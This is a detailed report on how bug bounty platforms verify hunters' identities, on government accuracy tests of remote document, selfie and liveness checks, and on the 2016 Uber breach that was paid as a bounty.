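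There is little evidence so far of how well the rule works. In a November 2026 update, Lee reported that the third quarter of 2026 had the highest report volume on record, 130% above the same quarter of 2025 and 22% above the second quarter of 2026. October was just below September's peak. The rule didn't bring the total down, but volume might have grown faster without it, and the total may include reports to vulnerability disclosure programs, which are exempt.

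Lee also wrote that the ratio of useful reports to noise was improving, but gave no figure for the ratio or for how much of the improvement came from the identity rule. In the same months, HackerOne also hired more triage staff, gave customers more control over who could submit, and introduced AI agents that close clear-cut spam and duplicates. The agents now process close to half of all reports. Nobody outside HackerOne can separate the effect of the identity rule from the effects of these other changes.

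The rule doesn't seem to have sharply reduced paid work. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026) in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that payouts to researchers rose 26% year over year in the first half of 2026 and grew even faster in the third quarter. Many hunters could still have left if a few productive ones earned enough more to make up for them.

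Lee's only comment on hunters' objections is that researchers adapted to new requirements and "spoke up when they disagreed with a decision". Lee doesn't say how many hunters failed or refused the check. The people with most reason to object are those who reported flaws under a pseudonym and never asked for money. They used to be able to submit to a bug bounty program and leave the reward unclaimed, but now they can stay anonymous only by using vulnerability disclosure programs or contacting a company outside the platform. A hunter who uses a VPN because she fears her own government has to turn it off for the check and send a foreign company her passport and real location.

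### "Verified" and "paid" are different facts

The new order made the green badge weaker evidence of ability. When HackerOne offered the standard check only after a valid report, the badge implied some ability. It didn't necessarily imply any earnings, because a valid report to a disclosure program could have been enough. Today Lena can create an account, spend five minutes with Veriff and have a badge within about three days, without ever having tested a system.

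A payment is still some evidence of skill. Under the current rules, it also implies that the hunter passed the identity check, filed a tax form and chose a payment method. But a verified hunter may have no tax form or bank details on file. HackerOne's *Payments & Taxes* lists a process for paying people without an account, so a person can earn a bounty without having a profile that could display a badge.

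Some programs already treat identity and track record as separate questions. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the maintainers of this widely used tool for running JavaScript began to require a signal of at least 1.0 after they received more low-quality reports than they could handle over the 2025 holidays. Signal measures how consistently a hunter's reports turn out to be valid. HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* defines it as average reputation per report, and hunters gain or lose reputation each time a report is closed. From February 2026, newcomers with no signal could no longer report to Node.js through HackerOne, even if they proved their identity, and had to contact the maintainers on Slack instead.

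An AI developer can learn little more from a new hunter's green badge than it could by checking the passport itself. The badge shows that HackerOne has tied the person to a single verified profile, so a ban there should be hard to escape. Evidence of skill or good conduct over time has to come from the hunter's reports and payments.

### Who can't pass, and who can see the result

HackerOne makes no exceptions for documents that Veriff doesn't support, and staff won't review them by hand. Until a hunter has a supported document, she can't receive rewards or submit to bug bounty programs. Veriff updates its list of supported documents regularly, so a document may become acceptable later. A hunter whose national identity card isn't on the list may still pass the check with a passport.

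Applicants for the standard check must also be at least 18. HackerOne's terms let people aged 13 to 17 use the platform with a parent's agreement, and the company tells them to ask its support team about other ways to verify.

Most of the reasons HackerOne lists for rejection have nothing to do with dishonesty. They include an expired document, a blurred photo, an unreadable barcode and looking the wrong way during the selfie. HackerOne can also change a result from approved to rejected after a manual review, for example because the hunter used a VPN. Honest hunters can be rejected in these ways, but they can usually try again. After two failures in a row, they have to ask support for a new link.

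HackerOne is unclear about who can see the result. It tells hunters that program teams can't see their verification status, but on the same page it says that verified hunters have a green badge on their profile. The most likely explanation is that program staff can't see whether an application is pending or why it failed, while anyone who opens the profile can see that a hunter has passed. The privacy policy supports this reading. With the hunter's consent, HackerOne may tell customers that she has passed checks to a certain standard, but it doesn't give them the underlying data.

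A bug bounty program hardly needs the badge, because everyone who submits to it must now be verified. The badge is more useful to the staff of a disclosure program, whose reporters may or may not have shown an identity document. A missing badge is hard to interpret, because the hunter may have failed the check, let the verification expire, lacked a supported document or never applied.

### HackerOne Clear

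HackerOne Clear adds a criminal background check and a performance record to the identity check. HackerOne has run it since 2016 for customers with strict requirements, such as the US Department of Defense. Clear members get a blue badge instead of the green one.

To qualify, a hunter needs at least $15,000 in lifetime bounties, an impact score of at least 15 and a minimum signal score. Impact reflects the severity of the flaws a hunter reports. The identity help page and the data sheet put the signal threshold at 44, while HackerOne's *Background Checks* puts it at 4. Node.js screens out weak reporters with a signal threshold of 1.0, so 4 is far more plausible and 44 is probably a typing error.

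HackerOne invites hunters who meet the thresholds to take the criminal check, run by Checkr. It covers the past seven years and is repeated regularly. In the United States, Checkr uses a hunter's Social Security number to trace her address history and aliases, then searches criminal records, the sex offender registry and the OFAC list. Elsewhere it does as much as local law allows, so hunters with the same blue badge may have had quite different searches. The average check takes four to five days in the United States and 12 to 16 in the Netherlands.

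Customers can also invite a hunter who isn't in Clear, and that hunter then completes "the necessary checks". HackerOne doesn't say on its page for customers whether the $15,000 earnings threshold and the others still apply to hunters invited this way. The blue badge alone is therefore stronger evidence of the background check than of the earnings.

According to the data sheet, Clear hunters submit 205 times as many valid reports of high or critical severity as other hunters. This ratio is weak evidence about the value of the background check, because HackerOne selects Clear members for their results and the comparison group presumably includes many people who signed up and did almost nothing.

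Customers can learn more about Clear hunters than about others. If a program has its hunters sign a custom agreement, its staff can download a list with each signer's full name, username, Clear status and country, and sometimes an address. The customer can then match each signer's legal name to their username, which the badge alone doesn't allow.

Clear is closer than the green badge to what an AI developer would want, because it combines an identity check, a work history and a criminal record search. A clean search means only that Checkr found no disqualifying record in the places it could look. Clear also excludes hunters from more than a dozen countries and territories, including Iran, Hong Kong and Israel, whatever their conduct, because HackerOne considers criminal background checks illegal there. An Israeli hunter with $200,000 in bounties and no criminal record cannot get Clear's blue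 badge, only the green one, which is also open to someone who signed up last week.

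## Bugcrowd, Intigriti, YesWeHack and Immunefi

Like HackerOne, other bug bounty platforms describe their hunters as verified or vetted, but they differ in when and why they check. Some projects that pay in cryptocurrency don't ask for any documents.

### Bugcrowd and disposable accounts

Bugcrowd introduced its identity rule after a surge of poor reports in early 2026. In March, it announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from hunters working in traditional ways. It blamed beginners who submitted AI output without checking it, automated pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk, and security firms training AI systems.

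Bugcrowd says some firms sent it thin reports from many accounts under false identities (sock puppets) and used its triage staff's verdicts to train AI, which its terms forbid. Training an AI to find flaws takes many examples of reports marked valid or invalid. Hiring experts to mark them is expensive, but Bugcrowd's staff mark every report they receive.

At first, Bugcrowd required identity checks only for people with ten or more invalid reports, who had to pass one before submitting again. But an owner could abandon an account after nine bad reports and open another. In May 2026, Bugcrowd extended the check to everyone who submits to its managed bug bounty programs, including hunters with old accounts. It cited bad reports from new or rotating accounts, sock puppets used to get around penalties, and attempts to train AI on its feedback. Vulnerability disclosure programs and the bounty programs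 that Bugcrowd calls "on-demand" still require no check.

An outside company, Jumio, runs the check. Lena Novak first photographs her face with a webcam, because Jumio always rejects an uploaded selfie. She can then photograph her passport or upload an image of it, according to Bugcrowd. A forger has more time to edit an uploaded image than a live photograph, so checking an upload depends more on Jumio's ability to detect tampering. The result usually arrives within minutes, and Lena has five attempts before she must contact support.

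Bugcrowd automatically blocks a document already linked to another account, including a banned one. This stops Lena from using the same passport twice, but she may also have a driver's license. Bugcrowd also invites people with several nationalities to verify each nationality. To catch a banned hunter who returns with a different document, Bugcrowd would have to compare faces, or names and birth dates, and its instructions don't mention either comparison.

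A firm with twenty employees could also have each of them verify an account. Every check would be correct, but the firm would still have twenty accounts for collecting verdicts. The number of employees would limit how many accounts it could verify, whereas it could create email addresses without limit.

Bugcrowd promised to monitor the rule's effects, but neither its announcement nor its help page contains any figures. A fall in bad reports would be hard to attribute to the identity check because, in the same set of changes, Bugcrowd also limited how many reports a poorly performing account could have open at once and added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions. The limit reduces bad reports directly, and the identity check mainly makes it harder to evade the limit by opening a new account.

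### One check, or one every year

Bugcrowd says that verification is "designed to be a one-time process, not a recurring burden", so no scheduled check would reveal that an account had been sold. HackerOne's identity check expires after 12 months.

Bugcrowd also doesn't require hunters to verify their identity again if they had already done so for payments or a background check. A hunter's verified status in December 2026 may therefore come from a check that the vendor's software carried out several years earlier, before today's tools for generating faces and documents existed. Anyone relying on that status would need to know when the check was done.

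Checking identity only once is reasonable for Bugcrowd, which wants its bans to last. A hunter who sells her account cannot verify another one with the same document. Yearly renewal would also make honest hunters send their passports again and risk rejection over a blurred photo. A single check is much less useful to an AI developer, who needs to know who is using the account now.

### Intigriti checks identity before it pays

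Intigriti, a Belgian platform, lets hunters register, test a company's website and submit a report before they show an identity document. Under its *Researcher Terms & Conditions*, a hunter normally receives a bounty only if she has passed an identity check, was the first to report the flaw and followed the rules. Claims to a bounty lapse six months after the date of the report, so a hunter who delays the check too long can lose the payment.

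Customers can require the check earlier by limiting a program to hunters who have already passed it. Intigriti says its vendor, Onfido, checks official documents and biometrics and looks for stolen IDs and impersonation. Hunters get at most three attempts, and those who pass get a note on their profile and access to more programs.

Intigriti isn't entirely consistent about why it verifies hunters' identities. Its *ID Verification Process* says the company must do so because it is registered in the EU, and lists KYC, tax and bookkeeping as the purposes. But its 2023 *Researcher Privacy Statement* bases the handling of identity data on the company's "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud and money laundering, and reserves "legal obligation" for sanctions screening and financial records. Under EU data protection law, a company relies on legitimate interest when it has a good reason to use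 someone's data but no law compels it to. The document check therefore looks at least partly like Intigriti's own choice, although DAC7 may require it to collect and check some of the same details for tax reporting.

Intigriti's rules are good for traceability. Lena may work under a pseudonym, but Intigriti can reveal her real name if a company claims she caused damage, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe she broke a program's rules. The terms don't require a court order for this. Intigriti keeps identity and screening data while she is registered and currently for ten years afterwards, compared with HackerOne's seven. It also repeats sanctions checks daily, so it would learn of a new listing sooner than a platform that screened her only once.

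In its sales material, Intigriti calls hunters "vetted" once they have passed the identity check. These hunters haven't had to pass a background check, unlike the researchers CISA calls vetted.

### YesWeHack leaves the money to a payment firm

YesWeHack, another European platform, has customers deposit reward money in an online wallet in advance. Under its *Terms and Conditions* (2025), an outside payment firm runs the wallet and is responsible for complying with financial regulations. The terms don't name the firm but describe it as subject to PSD2, the EU's main law on payment services.

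Like a bank, such a firm has to identify its customers, but it isn't clear whether hunters count as customers. If it opens an account in Lena's name, she has been through something close to a bank's KYC, but if it only sends money to her bank, it may not have checked her. Some form of KYC does exist at YesWeHack. It tells hunters who test its own site to leave the "Wallet or KYC features" alone because they belong to third parties.

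The Chinese technology company Tencent pays its bounties through YesWeHack. According to Tencent's *Receiving bounties for valid reports* (2023), a hunter whose report has earned a bounty receives an email asking her to claim it. If she has no YesWeHack account, she creates one, then submits a tax form and chooses a payment method. The instructions don't mention an identity document. At least for Tencent's hunters in 2023, someone could earn a bounty before joining YesWeHack or completing the payout steps.

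YesWeHack uses "vetted" more loosely than Intigriti does. In an offer to British public bodies, YesWeHack (2025) promises "a vetted, global community of security researchers" and describes even its public programs as open to vetted hackers. Its customer contract defines a bug bounty researcher as an independent person or company that registers and submits reports, but doesn't mention any check, so a buyer has to ask what the vetting consists of.

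The same offer lets customers track hunters' activity through a VPN, a private connection that carries the hunters' test traffic, and through labels that identify the hunters' software. If Lena went outside the permitted systems while using that connection, the customer could see it in the logs, but not from an identity document.

### Immunefi leaves the decision to each project

Immunefi specializes in cryptocurrency software, where a single flaw can expose hundreds of millions of dollars, so its bounties are large. Immunefi's *Welcome to Web3, cybersecurity’s most rewarding frontier* lists bounties of $10 million for a hunter called satya0x and $6 million for one called pwning.eth.

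Each project on Immunefi sets its own identity requirements, and the differences are considerable:

- In the program for its own software, Immunefi requires government identification from hunters who report critical flaws, and an external service checks it. For other reports, it may ask only for the hunter's country of residence.
- Quadrata, which makes digital identity passes, asks every paid hunter for a government ID and proof of residency.
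- Cosmos, a network of blockchains, sends hunters to its own vendor, SumSub, according to Cosmos' *Verify your identity*.
- OnRe requires KYC and pays hunters itself, without passing the money through Immunefi, according to OnRe's *Bug Bounty Program*.

Immunefi labels its own program "KYC required", but for some high-severity flaws, which pay up to $10,000, a hunter may only have to name a country. Immunefi and Quadrata both ask for KYC information only after confirming that the report is valid. Under Immunefi's platform-wide *Rules*, which reinforce each project's requirements, hunters may not provide false KYC information or open several accounts, and those who fail to provide what a payment requires can lose the payment.

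Identity checks were once rare in this field. DL News' *LayerZero demands anonymous devs reveal identities to work on new bug bounty* describes the change in 2023, when LayerZero, whose software connects blockchains, launched a $15 million program on Immunefi that required hunters to identify themselves. Supporters cited tax and money laundering rules and the risk of paying North Korean hackers posing as honest researchers. They also worried that a project's own developers could report flaws they already knew about to collect the bounty. An identity check would catch a developer who did this under her real name, but not one who had a friend report the flaw.

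Opponents replied that many of the best researchers work anonymously, and that the checks shut out honest people in sanctioned places. A hunter in Cuba who finds a serious flaw can't lawfully collect the reward from most projects, so she has less reason to report it. This is a real drawback, but liability under sanctions law is strict, so a US project could be liable for paying her even if it never asked who she was or where she lived.

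### What a wallet payment reveals

Suppose a project pays "tidepool" $20,000 in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, without any identity check. The project has her handle, her report, her wallet address, and probably an email address. The payment is public on the blockchain, so anyone can follow the money to the next wallet. Investigators may be able to get a name if the money reaches an exchange that identifies its customers, but they may never get one if she spends it or trades it privately.

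Lena can later prove that she controls the same wallet by signing a message with its secret key. This would let her connect a new account to an old bounty without revealing her name. But the signature proves only that she has the key, which its first owner could have given or sold to her.

Someone paid under a public handle may still have had to prove their identity. The code auditor Alphasoup, who is known only by that name, told DL News that all the substantial bounties they had received had required their identity "in one way or another". The list of record payouts therefore doesn't show whether anyone checked satya0x's identity.

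Some crypto projects pay hunters without knowing who they are. BattleChain's *Identity Requirements* lets a project choose between anonymous, pseudonymous and named hunters. The anonymous level requires no verification, and its bounties are typically capped at $100,000 to $1 million. At the pseudonymous level, the hunter only has to keep using the same handle.

Identity checks differ on other crypto platforms. Cantina requires a check by the vendor Persona before it pays anyone, even though all its payments go to wallets. HackenProof's *KYC* rules require hunters who are tax residents of the EU to pass a check before withdrawing money, while others need one only if the company or program requires it. Two hunters could therefore report equally serious flaws to the same company, and only the one who is an EU tax resident would have to show a document. The rule probably has more to do with EU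 tax reporting than with differences in risk.

### How Bugbop catches duplicates

Bugbop, a small platform, tries to recognize returning hunters without storing their passports. It uses Stripe Identity, a service of the payment company Stripe, which keeps the document and selfie. Bugbop's *Identity Verification* explains that the platform stores only one-way fingerprints, which are codes calculated from the data. The same data always produces the same code, but the data can't be recovered from the code.

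Bugbop makes one fingerprint from the document number and another from the hunter's name and date of birth. If Lena opens a second account with the same passport, the first fingerprint matches. If she renews her passport or uses her driver's license, the document number changes, but the second fingerprint still matches. Bugcrowd's block on reused documents wouldn't stop her in that case unless Bugcrowd also compared other details.

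The second fingerprint would be the same for two people who share a name and birthday, but it could differ for one person whose documents spell the name differently, such as "Novák" and "Novak", unless Bugbop standardizes names first. Document numbers are short, so a thief who stole their fingerprints might recover the numbers by trying every possibility, unless Bugbop had mixed a secret into the calculation.

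A match doesn't automatically lead to a ban. Bugbop lets a person have several accounts but hunt from only one of them. Hunters can start the check once they have earned $20, and they need it for every kind of payout, including cryptocurrency.

### Six meanings of "verified"

The table compares the platforms' ordinary checks, leaving out background checks and other special programs.

| Platform | When the hunter must pass | Vendor | Renewal | Duplicate detection | Who holds the documents | Payment without ID |
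|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Before reporting to a bug bounty program | Veriff | Every 12 months | One verified profile per person | Veriff and HackerOne | No |
| Bugcrowd | Before reporting to a managed bounty program | Jumio | None planned | Blocks a document linked to another account | Jumio; unclear whether Bugcrowd keeps copies | Not in managed programs |
| Intigriti | Before a bounty, or earlier if the program requires it | Onfido | None mentioned | None described | Onfido collects them; Intigriti keeps identity data | No, by default |
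| YesWeHack | Unclear; payout steps followed a valid report at Tencent | Unnamed | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the outside provider | Unclear |
| Immunefi | After a valid report, if the project requires it | Varies by project | Varies by project | Rule against multiple accounts | Usually the vendor or the project | Yes, in some programs |
| Bugbop | Before a payout, or earlier for some restricted programs | Stripe Identity | None mentioned | Fingerprints of document number and of name with birth date | Stripe | No |

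A verified hunter on Bugcrowd or HackerOne may never have found a flaw, while one on Bugbop has normally earned at least $20. A paid hunter on Immunefi has found a real flaw, but the project that paid her may know nothing about her except a country and a wallet address. An AI developer that accepted "verified by a bug bounty platform" as a qualification would treat all these hunters as equivalent.

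Each platform also checks for duplicates only among its own accounts. If Bugcrowd bans Lena for reporting fifty invented flaws, it can block her passport, but she can use the same passport to pass Intigriti's check the next day. Intigriti would identify her correctly but would have no reason to know about the ban.

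## US government tests of document and selfie checks

Bug bounty platforms use outside vendors to check documents and faces, such as Veriff for HackerOne and Jumio for Bugcrowd. The reliability of a "verified" label therefore depends on how often the vendor's software makes mistakes. In tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the best systems for comparing a selfie with an ID photo almost never mistook one person for another, but most systems for checking whether the ID was genuine accepted too many fakes. In a separate government study, even the best of five services rejected about one in ten honest people.

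### What the software does with a photo and a selfie

Suppose Lena Novak photographs her driver's license and then her face. The software validates the license, matches her face to the portrait on it, and runs a liveness check on the selfie. It matches the faces by converting the portrait and the selfie into templates (numerical summaries of a face) and calculating how similar they are. An active liveness check asks Lena to do something, such as move her head, while a passive one only analyzes the image.

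The software can make two kinds of mistake at each step: a false acceptance, which is passing a fake document or an impostor, and a false rejection, which is failing a genuine document or an honest person. Vendors can reduce one kind of error by moving a cutoff, but this increases the other. If Lena's selfie scores 0.82 against her portrait and the cutoff is 0.80, she passes. A cutoff of 0.85 would stop more impostors but also reject Lena. Both error rates are therefore needed to judge the software, since software that rejected everybody would never accept an impostor.

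An honest person has to pass all three steps, so false rejections add up. If each step wrongly rejected 3% of honest users, and the errors were independent, about 9% would fail at least one. Strong face matching can't make up for weak document validation, because it compares the selfie with the document's portrait without checking that the document is genuine.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

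The DHS Science and Technology Directorate launched the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025 and ran it at the Maryland Test Facility. Its partners were the Transportation Security Administration, the Homeland Security Investigations Forensic Laboratory and NIST, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Remote Identity Validation Rally*. The Rally followed the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, a similar DHS program that began in 2023.

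Both programs tested the three steps in separate tracks. For each measure in the Rally, DHS set a threshold for minimum acceptable performance and a stricter goal for mature products.

| Track | Systems tested | Met every threshold | Met every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Selfie matching | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Liveness | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The Maryland Test Facility publishes the results under aliases, so a company is publicly linked to its results only if it identifies itself. Companies with good results have more reason to do so, and they choose which figures to advertise.

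### Most document checks accepted too many fakes

*Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes how DHS used smartphone images of genuine and counterfeit IDs for the document track. The Homeland Security Investigations laboratory helped supply the fakes. Accounts of the rest of the collection differ. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* mentions IDs from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, tested between July 2025 and January 2026.

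Five of the seven systems missed the threshold for false acceptance, and four missed the threshold for false rejection. Only one met the security goal, and a different one met the usability goal. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies them and gives their error rates:

| System | Fake documents accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
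|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% |

Microblink's software would accept about 9 of 1,000 fakes like those in the test, and Incode's would accept about 138. Honest users would prefer Incode's, which would reject 6 of 1,000 genuine documents, compared with 32 for Microblink's. In its own summary, Incode claims the "lowest document fraud rate" in this track, but it bases the claim on its rate of rejecting genuine documents, which doesn't measure how much fraud it caught. A platform relying on such a summary could easily choose a vendor to catch fakes when that vendor's advantage is in accepting genuine documents.

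According to Microblink's webinar page, nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. Microblink has a commercial interest in that claim, but at least one system did worse than chance. It rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a fake was more likely to pass than a real license.

It is hard to tell whether document validation has improved, because DHS never released detailed results from the earlier program, which tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine state IDs and 1,000 fakes. DHS found that accuracy depended on which state issued the ID and which phone took the picture. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, a figure NIST then included in its identity guidelines.

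### Selfie matching worked much better

The selfie track involved 1,632 volunteers and three phones, an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and Samsung Galaxy S22. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* sets out what DHS required:

| Error | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software can't process the selfie | 5% | 1% |
| Software can't process the ID image | 5% | 1% |
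| Software rejects a genuine match | 5% | 1% |
| Software accepts an impostor | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Five systems met all four goals. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* identifies four of the companies as Paravision, Aware, Incode and Shufti. The fifth has not identified itself. Paravision reports that its system had 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about one in 300,000. The other four systems had between 60 and 146.

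These rates are for randomly paired strangers. When DHS compared people of similar age, sex and race, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher. Shufti says its software made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates on this harder test, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A vendor that quotes only its rate for random strangers leaves out this more realistic risk.

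Three of the weaker systems rejected more than half of the genuine matches. Some couldn't crop and extract the portrait from the ID, so they failed before comparing any faces. The earlier program had the same problem, and 55% of all its errors occurred while the software was processing the document.

Only one of 16 systems met every benchmark in that earlier program, so five of 16 looks like progress, although the entrants and the criteria may have changed. The earlier test showed that a system's actual error rate can differ greatly from the rate its vendor's settings are meant to produce. DHS aimed for one false match in 10,000. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that when DHS checked 14 systems on new data with random impostors, four made at least three times as many false matches as expected, and five made no more than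 a third of the expected number.

Some of the smaller percentages are based on only a few cases. Paravision's highest failure rate for processing ID images, just under 0.35%, came from a single failure in 298 attempts with Maryland licenses on one phone model.

### Liveness checks either missed attacks or annoyed users

DHS tested six active and 12 passive liveness systems with 645 volunteers and the same three phone models. It staged attacks in three classes, from low to high effort, and measured how many attacks each system missed and how many real people it rejected.

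Eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for real users, but only Paravision's met the threshold for attacks. Paravision's *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026) reports that the next-best passive system's error rate was eight times Paravision's, so the other eleven each missed roughly 14% of attacks or more. A passive check that rarely rejects real users may therefore still miss many attacks.

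The active systems had the opposite weakness. Three of the six were good enough at stopping attacks, but only two met the threshold for real users, which was a 5% rejection rate. Idemia's was the only active system to meet every threshold. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and the companies' own announcements give these figures for the three strongest systems:

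| System | Type | Attacks missed | Real people rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | About 18 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |

Identy.io's software stopped every attack but narrowly missed the threshold for real users. Aware also announced a perfect score, although Mobile ID World's account covers only the two easier classes of attack. A result of zero successful attacks depends on which attacks DHS chose, and an attacker with more time or money than the testers might succeed.

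### A second round for deepfakes

Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that DHS began expanding the Rally in September 2026 to explicitly target AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. A deepfake is an AI-generated image, video or voice that imitates a person. The second round has benchmarks for document validation, selfie matching, liveness and deepfake detection, and uses tougher datasets than the first, according to Singal (2026) in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

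The first round's error rates may understate how often an attacker using current image generators would succeed. Microblink's 0.88%, for example, was measured on fakes that DHS had assembled by January 2026. The harder data in the second round should give a better estimate. DHS plans to repeat the tests and to publish companies' names with their results from the third round on.

### How often honest people fail

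In the Rally, volunteers at a test facility use phones that the testers chose, and each step is scored separately. A bug bounty hunter has to pass every step at home, on her own phone and in whatever light she has. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US federal agencies, studied conditions closer to hers. Its findings were relevant to agencies because remote identity checks spread through unemployment insurance during and after the pandemic, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024).

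*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people across the United States and its territories. Between August 2023 and April 2024, each participant photographed an ID card and took a selfie for five commercial services, given animal names in the study, in random order. The researchers reviewed the transactions by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so almost all the rejections were of honest people.

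| Service | Honest people rejected | Range the study treats as equitable |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% |

The ranges are meant to separate real differences between demographic groups from chance. To calculate them, the researchers redrew the participants at random 1,000 times, each time recording the largest gap between any group's new rejection rate and its original one. They used a value near the top of those gaps as the margin on either side of the service's average, and counted any group outside that margin as treated inequitably.

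Dingo rejected Black participants and participants with the darkest skin tones at rates above its equitable range. Wombat rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants at a rate below its range. Marmot and Badger rejected every group at rates within their ranges, but the ranges are wide. Marmot could have rejected 7% of one group and 14% of another and still counted as equitable.

Taken together, the results for dark skin are more worrying than the finding against Dingo alone. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog also came close to their upper limits for the 576 participants with the darkest skin tones. The same people used every service, so the results aren't independent, but it would be rash to assume that only Dingo has a problem.

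Active liveness checks also rejected older users more often. In the earlier DHS program, they failed 9% of real users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. According to Paravision's announcement, DHS again found higher error rates among older users on some active systems in the Rally. Passive checks rejected far fewer real users, and the median passive system in the earlier program rejected none.

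The share of hunters who can never get verified could be lower or higher than the one in ten suggested by GSA's figures. Participants weren't told whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again, whereas Bugcrowd gives hunters five attempts. Some rejections may also have been correct, because Fatima and colleagues hadn't yet separated out causes such as an expired license. But they also left out everyone who gave up partway through, and those people may have found the technology hardest to use.

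The study doesn't show whether the services that rejected the most honest people were also the best at stopping fraud. The researchers slipped known fraudulent attempts into the tests to make sure vendors hadn't tuned their software to accept everyone, but they didn't publish how many the services caught.

### Applying the results to bug bounty hunters

None of these error rates can be assigned to Veriff, Jumio or Persona, because DHS and GSA kept vendors anonymous and these three companies aren't among those that identified themselves in the Rally results above. They may not have taken part. A company that did knows its alias, as the public announcements show, so a bounty platform or an AI developer could ask a vendor for its alias before signing a contract.

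Another obstacle is that DHS and GSA tested American IDs, while many hunters would show a foreign passport or national identity card. In the earlier DHS program, accuracy varied even between US states' cards, so a good score on Maryland licenses is weak evidence of accuracy on Slovenian identity cards. Software might do better on passports, which follow an international format, but these tests didn't measure that.

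A deployed service can also use more information than images of a card and a face. Fatima and colleagues expect better results where a service can compare a license with the records of the motor vehicle department that issued it. Staff can review doubtful cases, and software can look for suspicious devices or connections. These extra checks can catch impostors who pass the image checks, but they can also wrongly reject legitimate users. HackerOne, for instance, can reverse an approval because the hunter used a VPN, as many honest security researchers do.

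Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, is reducing its dependence on photographs. In September 2026 it added mobile driver's licenses as part of a wider expansion of cryptographic, biometric and device-based defenses (Kimery, 2026, *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*). The issuing state signs a mobile license cryptographically, so a service can check the signature instead of judging whether a picture of a plastic card looks genuine. HackerOne's hunters can't use mobile licenses yet because HackerOne's identity check accepts only physical documents.

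## How payout records were used to trace people at Uber in 2016 and HackerOne in 2022

A payout check records whom a platform paid, which may help trace that person later. Uber and HackerOne have each had to find people who collected bounties dishonestly. Uber identified two intruders in the winter of 2016–17, apparently without using its records of paying them. In 2022, HackerOne used payment records to link a fraudulent account to one of its employees. The payout check didn't prevent the misconduct in either case.

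### A ransom paid as a bounty

On November 14, 2016, Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, received an email from someone calling himself "John Doughs", who claimed to have copied Uber's database. Vasile Mereacre in Toronto and Brandon Glover in Winter Springs, Florida, were behind the name. Courthouse News' *Former Uber security chief details hunt for hackers behind 2016 data breach* describes how they got in. They collected email addresses and passwords that had leaked from other websites and tried them on GitHub, where Uber's engineers stored code. One combination worked, and in the code they found a key to Uber's storage at Amazon Web Services. They used it to download data on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers.

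Mereacre demanded a six-figure payment, but Uber's bug bounty program had a published maximum of $10,000. Sullivan also had a reason to keep the break-in quiet, because ten days earlier he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which was investigating a very similar 2014 breach at Uber. *Summons in a Criminal Case* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020) includes an FBI agent's affidavit alleging that Sullivan told his team to treat the new breach as a bug bounty, although the program's terms didn't allow rewards for taking user data. According to Courthouse News, a prosecutor later told the appeals court that Sullivan had to make the program private and raise its maximum to $100,000.

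Uber paid the two men $100,000 in bitcoin through HackerOne in December 2016. It was by far the largest bounty Uber had ever paid.

HackerOne had little chance of noticing that this was a ransom. It hosted Uber's program but didn't manage it (Korosec, 2017). Marten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, told a U.S. Senate hearing in February 2018 (*Senate Hearing 115-656*) that reports went to the customer without HackerOne seeing their contents, and that the customer then told HackerOne whom to pay and how much. A payout check in such a system covers who receives the money but not what it is for. Mickos also said that HackerOne's policies forbid extortion payments, but that it had found no violation by Uber and hadn't penalized Uber's account.

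### The names and tax forms the intruders gave

Uber wanted the two men to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it paid them. They signed with pseudonyms, and Uber paid them even though they "refused to provide their true names", according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

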